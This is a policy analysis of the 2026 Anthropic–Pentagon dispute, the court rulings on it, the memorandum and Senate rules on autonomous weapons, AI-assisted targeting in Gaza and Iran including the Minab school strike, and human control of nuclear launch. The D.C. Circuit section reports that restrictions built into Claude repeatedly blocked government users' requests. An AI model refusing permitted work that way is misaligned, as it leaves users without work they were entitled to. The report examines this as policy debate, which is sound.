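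At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even outside defense. The formal letter reached the company on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

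The Pentagon denied wanting to do what the contract prohibited. Its spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two limits would not have blocked anything the military then planned to do, and the dispute was over who had the right to rule those uses out.

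### Who should decide

In the government's view, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and elected leaders and their officers choose how to fight within the law. Voters can remove a president who misuses weapons, but not a software company's executives. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might discover mid-war that one program in a targeting system permits an operation that another forbids. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court. Thayer says a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

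Michael made a more specific complaint in his memorandum justifying the designation, writing that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Such a call would put a company employee in the loop who could veto an operation despite having little knowledge of the battlefield and no place in the chain of command. The Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The call would have been a way to get an exception to a prohibition, so the objection to the call is not an argument against the prohibition itself.

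Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer may be the first to know when its product cannot do a job safely, even if that use is lawful. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and nobody can undo a mistaken attack. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the proposed limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer answers much of the democratic objection, because a company does not overrule the government by declining to sell something the government can buy elsewhere.

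The safety argument is also limited because it supports a restriction only until tests show the model can do the work, and the Pentagon has its own testers, who could reasonably claim a say in when that is. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and a more reliable model would not remove that objection. On surveillance, it argued partly that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and partly that existing law was not written to account for what AI makes possible. The second point is a criticism of the law, which is for Congress to fix.

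The two positions are compatible, even in their strongest forms. The government can insist on being able to use a model for any lawful purpose, the company can refuse to sell on those terms, and the Pentagon can buy a different model. Neither position is a reason to treat the company as a security risk for refusing.

### What OpenAI's clause is worth

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. OpenAI accepted a clause that forbids autonomous use only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

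The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment rather than human control. Pentagon policy allows a weapon that selects its own targets if it has passed the senior review, and the clause apparently does too. The clause therefore adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. Those rules can also change without OpenAI's consent, and three months later the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

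Such a clause still has some value because it turns a violation of internal policy into a breach of contract, which gives the supplier grounds to object or leave. It would be stronger if it referred to the policy in force on the day of signing, because later revisions could not then weaken it. It would also be stronger if Congress required human control by law, since the Pentagon could not repeal that requirement by memorandum.

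Anthropic's limit would have applied even where Pentagon policy allowed autonomous use, but it was not much easier to enforce. Lin's order describes the limit as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once it was running on military systems. An officer who used Claude to direct an autonomous weapon would have broken the agreement, but Anthropic might never have found out.

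In an internal memorandum that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the government's business, so the remark is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work. The wording of the deal's clause on autonomous weapons is weak, regardless of any protection the technical safeguards may add.

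### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. In California, it challenged the designation under a 2010 procurement statute, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, it challenged a parallel designation under a 2018 supply-chain law.

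Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company might deliver a sabotaged update in the future. Lin thought this fear was hard to reconcile with Michael's email about being "very close" to a contract. But she noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

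The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

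The courts also gave different weight to the restrictions in the software. Katsas noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas's concern is still fair, because training can make a model refuse a task even when its maker has no access to it after delivery, and a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operations, and those tests could detect a tendency to refuse ordinary military tasks.

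The second ruling has drawn criticism from outside the company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, even though Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. The technology trade group CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Other AI companies that insist on a human-control clause stronger than the Pentagon's own policy could now be designated supply-chain risks as well as lose the contract.

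On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Until the court acts, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

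### What the presidential memorandum orders

Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, while both cases were under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required it to review the directive every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not specify what the directive should require of the person who uses a weapon, and it never uses the phrase "human judgment".

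Its closest requirement is that military AI be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This describes a human on the loop, who does not have to approve attacks.

Several provisions appear to respond to Anthropic. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum does not repeat the phrase "any lawful use". A ban on remote shut-off would not have affected Anthropic, which had no power to shut off its systems remotely. The contract-termination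 clause is broader and vaguer, and an agency could more easily use it against a supplier that insists on limits.

The memorandum has won praise for making commanders accountable. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, welcomes this in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, and sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits. But the accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable only for "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before it concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. An officer who approves a mistaken strike still answers for it under military law and the ordinary chain of command, to which the memorandum adds nothing specific. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that even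 for civil liberties, the memorandum sets up no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty.

Horowitz's co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum leaves the central question of the Anthropic dispute open. The government has established that it wants to control the systems it deploys, but not who decides what it may lawfully do with them. That could be the supplier, the executive, the courts or Congress, and Nguyen would give the authority to Congress.

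The 90-day deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally or civilians. Such an incident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to US forces. The question about friendly fire is reasonable, given the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

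NOTUS' *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official answered such worries by saying the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text has no such general rule. If the department means the statement as a promise, it could include it in the rewritten directive.

### The Senate's attempt to put the standard into law

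Congress could settle part of the question by statute. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which sets rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the rules mostly follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

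The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also describes what a system needs for that to be possible:

- Human operators must be able to supervise it, with adequate monitoring data.
- They must have a way to intervene or end its operation, and a fail-safe that lets them take manual control.
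- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The draft would also make the directive's senior review a legal requirement, and a separate clause would prohibit leaving a nuclear launch decision to AI.

The supervision requirement might matter most for weapons that search for targets while out of contact with their operators, which the directive permits. A law that requires supervision and a means of intervention could rule out such weapons, depending on how strictly the Pentagon reads "allow for". The requirement could achieve little for faster weapons, since a crew as badly informed as the Patriot's can supervise a weapon and still fire on friendly forces.

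Records of target selection would help investigators after an incident. The RAF inquiry could reconstruct the Tornado shootdown because investigators learned what the crew had seen on their screen. With an AI system, they would need to know which sensor data the model received, which objects it evaluated and what confidence score it assigned to each. A machine-learning model may have no readable "logic" to record beyond those inputs and outputs. Even so, they would help investigators distinguish a faulty model from an operator who ignored a warning, and without them the operator is likely to be blamed in either case.

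The draft would also create an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone dies. The repository would depend on units reporting their own mistakes and on staff being available to study the reports. The draft gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

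The Senate is no clearer than the Pentagon on the central standard. NOTUS notes that the Senate text does not spell out what appropriate human judgment would look like in planning an attack. Putting the phrase into a statute would stop the executive from dropping it, which is valuable when the president has just ordered a rewrite. Officials would still decide what the phrase means, however. The list of design features is more valuable because a tester can check whether a weapon has a means of termination.

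The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on June 5. It would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but would leave the details to the department. In July, Liang considered final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain. The Senate's requirements are not binding until a final text passes, and Congress had still not finished the annual defense bill on December 3, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering stricter chip export controls for the bill.

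### A command for autonomous warfare

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use more of these weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He wants it to combine buying with operations and move decisions and money closer to frontline units, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Senate committee's draft also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

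The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A planning team called Project Agincourt has until October 1, 2027 to bring it to an initial operating capability, and the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the team's November 30 memorandum, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not pass (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

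Putting buyers and users together could improve human control, because operators would quickly find out when an interface hides information they need and could get engineers to change it. But if the organisation's "service-like" powers include the services' task of judging which weapons are exempt from senior review, the Pentagon's closest scrutiny, that decision would fall to a body whose mission is to field autonomous weapons quickly.

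## Human approval of targets proposed by software

The Pentagon's directive mainly regulates weapons, but in Gaza and Iran, armies also used software that only proposes people and places to attack. A person then approves the strike. This approval puts a human in the loop, but its value depends on what that person can check in the time available.

### From detection to strike

The US military and its allies divide an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Analysts pick something out of the sensor data, establish where and what it is, and follow it. Staff then choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, take legal advice and ask a commander for approval. After the strike, someone checks the result. Planned attacks on fixed sites such as naval bases involve similar work, but analysts can spend weeks or years compiling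 information on the target.

Software now contributes to most of these steps. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven began in 2017 as a program that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. It now takes in more than 179 data feeds, Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026). Since late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude was added to the system, commanders have been able to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations.

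In March 2026 a defense official said the military might ask generative AI which targets on a list to strike first, with humans vetting the answer, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). By June the Pentagon had a tool meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds", Tucker (2026) reports in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The tool is built on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

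The commander's approval comes late in this sequence. By then software may have influenced which objects the analysts noticed, which target ranked first and which weapon was paired with it. The commander can reject what the software proposes but cannot easily find out what it left out. Traditional planning has some protection against this because many planners with different expertise check one another's work. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* doubts that anyone can inspect an AI system's reasoning in the same way.

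### Why rules for weapons miss the software

A program that only recommends targets falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person approves them. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the military also tends to apply the definition to the drone or missile that delivers the force, not to the software that directs it. The directive's tests and senior review can therefore cover a missile but not the program that proposed its target, even though a missile that works as designed will hit a school if given the school's coordinates.

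Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Targeting software could count as a means or method of warfare. But lawyers disagree about whether a state must repeat the review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional debate. After such a change, the earlier review may reveal little about the model in use.

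### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. A related system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people and that the army knew roughly 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. They said officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was male.

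The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and that its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently. The Cove recounts that the military called the published figures "baseless in fact".

If the reported figures were right and applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. But the list counts people the software marked, not people whom officers approved for attack or people killed. Outsiders don't know how the army measured the error rate or what it counted as an error. The 20-second figure may leave out earlier work by other analysts, as the Israeli account implies.

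The military could resolve many questions about human approval by publishing how long each approval took and how often officers rejected a recommendation. If a program is wrong about one person in ten and reviewers reject almost nobody, they are missing most of its errors. Without records of who approved a particular strike and what that officer had seen, outsiders cannot establish who should be held responsible for a mistake.

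Less evidence is available about Gospel. The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here* cites reporting that the number of targets Israel identified in ten days rose from 10 to 100 as it adopted AI. Reviewers therefore had ten times as many targets to check, though the increase does not prove that the targets were worse. It is unclear from the figure whether the army added reviewers.

Peter Layton, writing for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that such systems also change how their users think. He says they favour what can be measured and easier targets, and encourage automation bias and a bias towards acting. The Cove uses his argument to call the Lavender approvals a failure of human thinking. Unlike Layton's general concern, that judgement depends on the disputed 20-second figure.

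### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first week, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said under oath that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Schogol, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, 2026).

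Accounts differ on what the software contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both could be true if a point of interest becomes a target only after an officer examines it. In that case, the thoroughness of the examination is important.

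Cooper insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Manson does not dispute that commanders make the final decision, but she worries that the work leading up to it now moves so fast that the military is losing its ability to cross-check. She told GZERO Media that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and can now process 5,000.

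Retired commanders see a benefit in the same capacity. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software that analyzes this information could spare civilians as well as find enemies, if someone sets it to look for signs of civilian life.

There is little published evidence that Maven makes targeting more accurate. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its performance in Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Recorded harm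 rose after AI was introduced, but the rise alone does not establish that the software caused it.

In April, the Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that all the services follow, but did not publish it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a June Bloomberg report based on internal documents. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The new text would allow AI to start some steps while a person supervises, which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop for those steps. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets by themselves and that military leaders still decide on the use of force.

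The official's assurance covers the strike but not the steps before it. If AI may only start a search for a vehicle that a drone has lost, little changes. If it may also nominate the target and match a weapon to it, the commander's approval could be the first human decision in the process. Because the doctrine remains unpublished, the public cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

### The school in Minab

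On the first morning of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Just Security explains that the Revolutionary Guard's navy used other buildings on the school's block, and that those buildings were lawful targets.

US databases had listed the whole compound as military for years, although by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123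 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, but its headline goes further than the findings. Unnamed officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. The officials described several failures, and people made the false entry in the database.

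Later findings attribute part of the failure to catch the error to the software. Maven had cut the time staff spent building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

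*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify existing intelligence failures without creating them. In Minab, AI helped turn an old record into a target before anyone looked at a recent photograph.

Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Despite these cuts, the Air Force's new targeting publication, released on May 1, added requirements on reducing civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

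Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence. These checks could have caught the Minab error if the software had had access to the 2019 note or to recent imagery. They also give a hurried reviewer another reason to assume that the software has already checked the intelligence.

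### How many minutes each target gets

A simple calculation shows how the pace of targeting limits review. A day has 1,440 minutes. If a cell works around the clock and its teams handle one target at a time, the average review time is:

minutes per target = 1,440 × number of teams ÷ targets per day

| Targets a day | Source of the figure | One team | Ten teams | Teams needed for an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
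| 500 | Average over the 96 hours in Stanley's declaration | 2 min 53 s | 28 min 48 s | 21 |
| 1,000 | First day of the Iran war | 1 min 26 s | 14 min 24 s | 42 |
| 5,000 | Maven's reported daily capacity | 17 s | 2 min 53 s | 209 |

At Maven's reported capacity, a single team would have less time per target than the 20 seconds in the disputed Lavender account. In an eight-hour day, the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would have had 29 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Spending an hour on each would have taken that person 125 working days.

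The military has not published the number of teams, so the table gives limits rather than measurements. The 5,000 figure is what the software can process, and commanders may approve far fewer. Many first-day targets were fixed sites that analysts could have reviewed long before the war. But old files have to be rechecked, and the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. If one team had three full days to recheck 1,000 files, it could spend a little over four minutes on each.

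A short final approval can still be sound if careful work came before it. The Cove describes a scene in which an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, including 30 for the legal officer. The recommendation rests on sixteen hours of observation by an allied intelligence cell whose members the commander has never met. In Minab, by contrast, staff compressed the earlier vetting.

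More time would not help a reviewer who sees only the same faulty database. A reviewer might study the Minab entry for an hour and find it consistent, but checking the 2018 satellite image for a minute could have been enough to stop the strike.

### Whether to count the software as a weapon

CSIS proposes to close the gap in the directive by changing its central definition. An autonomous weapon system would be "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. The aim is partly to speed up the military's adoption of autonomy, with the testing and accountability that the directive requires.

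The CSIS proposal is not entirely clear about which software the directive should cover. Its new definition would still exclude Maven if Maven's design required a human to approve every strike. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include Maven today and much other software, perhaps even a program that sorts satellite images. The Pentagon would have to choose between a narrow rule that excludes software like the system used in Iran and a broad one that could send hundreds of ordinary programs to senior review.

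Another objection to the broad version is that commanders have never seen all the evidence themselves. Human analysts have always decided which reports to pass on, and they are not considered weapons. People also make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which his snipers, machine-gun team and the radio intercepts all pointed to enemy fighters. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting machines make the decision.

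Intelligence was filtered before software began proposing targets, but a commander can ask an analyst why one building is on the list and another is not, and can learn over time whose judgment to trust. The commander may not be able to do the same with a program. A single flaw in a program can also affect thousands of recommendations at once, whereas an analyst's bad habit affects only the cases that analyst handles.

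These differences justify testing and record-keeping for targeting software, whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. Changing the label alone would invite evasion, since contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, as Just Security notes. As more direct measures, The Cove suggests that officers flag recommendations based on data of unknown origin or a recently updated model, and that a second person be required to approve the riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. In Minab, staff would then have had to find evidence other than the database entry, most obviously a recent image.

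### What a commander must have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders are responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was breaking the law of war or was about to, and they failed to take the feasible steps to prevent or punish the breach. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but command responsibility is also part of customary law, which binds every state.

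Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders may not ignore warnings they already have, though they are not required to know everything. Suppose a general learns that officers are approving Maven's target lists without opening the files, but does nothing. If those officers then commit war crimes, the general may be liable for those crimes. A mistake by the software alone does not make a commander liable under this doctrine, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

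An officer who approves a strike is directly responsible for that decision. The officer is judged by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, after taking feasible precautions to verify the target. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime, even if many civilians die. The software's recommendation is therefore not a complete defence, but it could help an officer who had good grounds to trust the system and no practical way to check further.

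Targeting software makes it harder to say what information was available. An officer with access to 179 data feeds cannot read everything in them. The 2019 note about the Minab school was in the US government's files, but a court would probably not treat it as information available to the approving officer, because it was stored in a separate system.

Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence went unheeded before the Minab school strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the officer who approved the target received those warnings, it would be harder to call the mistake reasonable. If someone more senior received them and didn't pass them on, much of the blame would belong to that person, though criminal liability would still require proof of a crime.

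Blaming individuals may also miss much of what went wrong, since no single officer disconnected the databases, cut the civilian-harm team and set the pace of the campaign. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021, and holds the Pentagon responsible as an institution. According to KEYT, an official told CNN that the failures behind Minab went back years and involved several layers.

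Independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. In September the Pentagon said the strike was still under investigation, and officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Until the Pentagon releases it, the public will not know who approved the target, what that person saw or whether anyone has been disciplined.

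## The rule that a human must decide on nuclear launch

Everyone knows in advance who has to approve a nuclear strike, which was not true of the strike on Minab. In the United States, only the president can order one. The American, British, French and Chinese governments have all publicly promised to keep a person in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is more than they have agreed on for any conventional weapon. The promises differ in how much of the work before and after the decision they cover.

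### What governments have promised

The broadest US promise is in the Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of nuclear policy under President Biden. In it, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have a nearly identical policy, which the UN General Assembly noted in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). They promise "human control and involvement" for the actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions". Because these promises include "informing" the decision, they also cover the work of detecting an attack and briefing the leader.

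When Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they agreed on a narrower principle, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not mention the steps that inform the decision or carry it out.

A month later, in the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. A system that launched unless an officer stopped it would put the officer on the loop rather than in it, and would violate the principle because nobody would have to act for the launch to happen.

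| Commitment | What a person must control | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Informing, making and executing the decision | Policy, which a president can change | Last formal review, with a new strategy in preparation |
| British and French policy | Informing and executing the decision | Political promise | No replacement announced |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | A broader but vaguer Trump–Xi understanding followed |
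| US defense act, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | Statute, but a statement of policy without a penalty | Still law |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Would be a binding ban | Not enacted |

The promise in the posture review is the most vulnerable of these. The Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The reported changes concern tactical weapons and the kinds of attack the United States plans for, not human control. But a new strategy could weaken the promise by leaving it out, much as the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 dropped the rule about weapons that lose contact with their operators.

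President Trump reached his own understanding with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action, so the understanding is consistent with the 2024 statement, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

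### The bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act would make part of the promise law by banning the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Democrats Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck. The draft also sets rules for conventional autonomous weapons.

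Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill on June 2 that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. The committee left out the targeting ban. Military planners prepare nuclear options long before a crisis, and a president with minutes to act chooses among them. If software had selected the targets, the president would still make the launch decision but might not know why a particular city or bunker was on the list. Gillibrand's bill would address this problem, which commanders also face with Maven's target lists.

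The scope of the committee's ban depends on what it means to use AI "for" a decision. Read broadly, the ban would outlaw a program that assessed an incoming attack for the president. The committee probably meant only to stop software from making the decision, since a ban on all AI that contributes to a launch decision would have covered much of what Gillibrand wanted to add.

### How states voted at the United Nations

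On December 1, 2025, the United States, Britain and France voted against a UN resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, including China's. The United Nations lists Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapons state supported the resolution.

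Three governments thus opposed a principle they had already accepted in their own policies. They may have objected to how far the text went. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over all command, control and communications systems, whereas the Western promises cover only "critical" actions and let each government decide which those are. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish doctrines that implement the principle, and it presented human control as an interim measure until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so a vote in favour would have created no new duty, though other states could have cited the text against the three governments.

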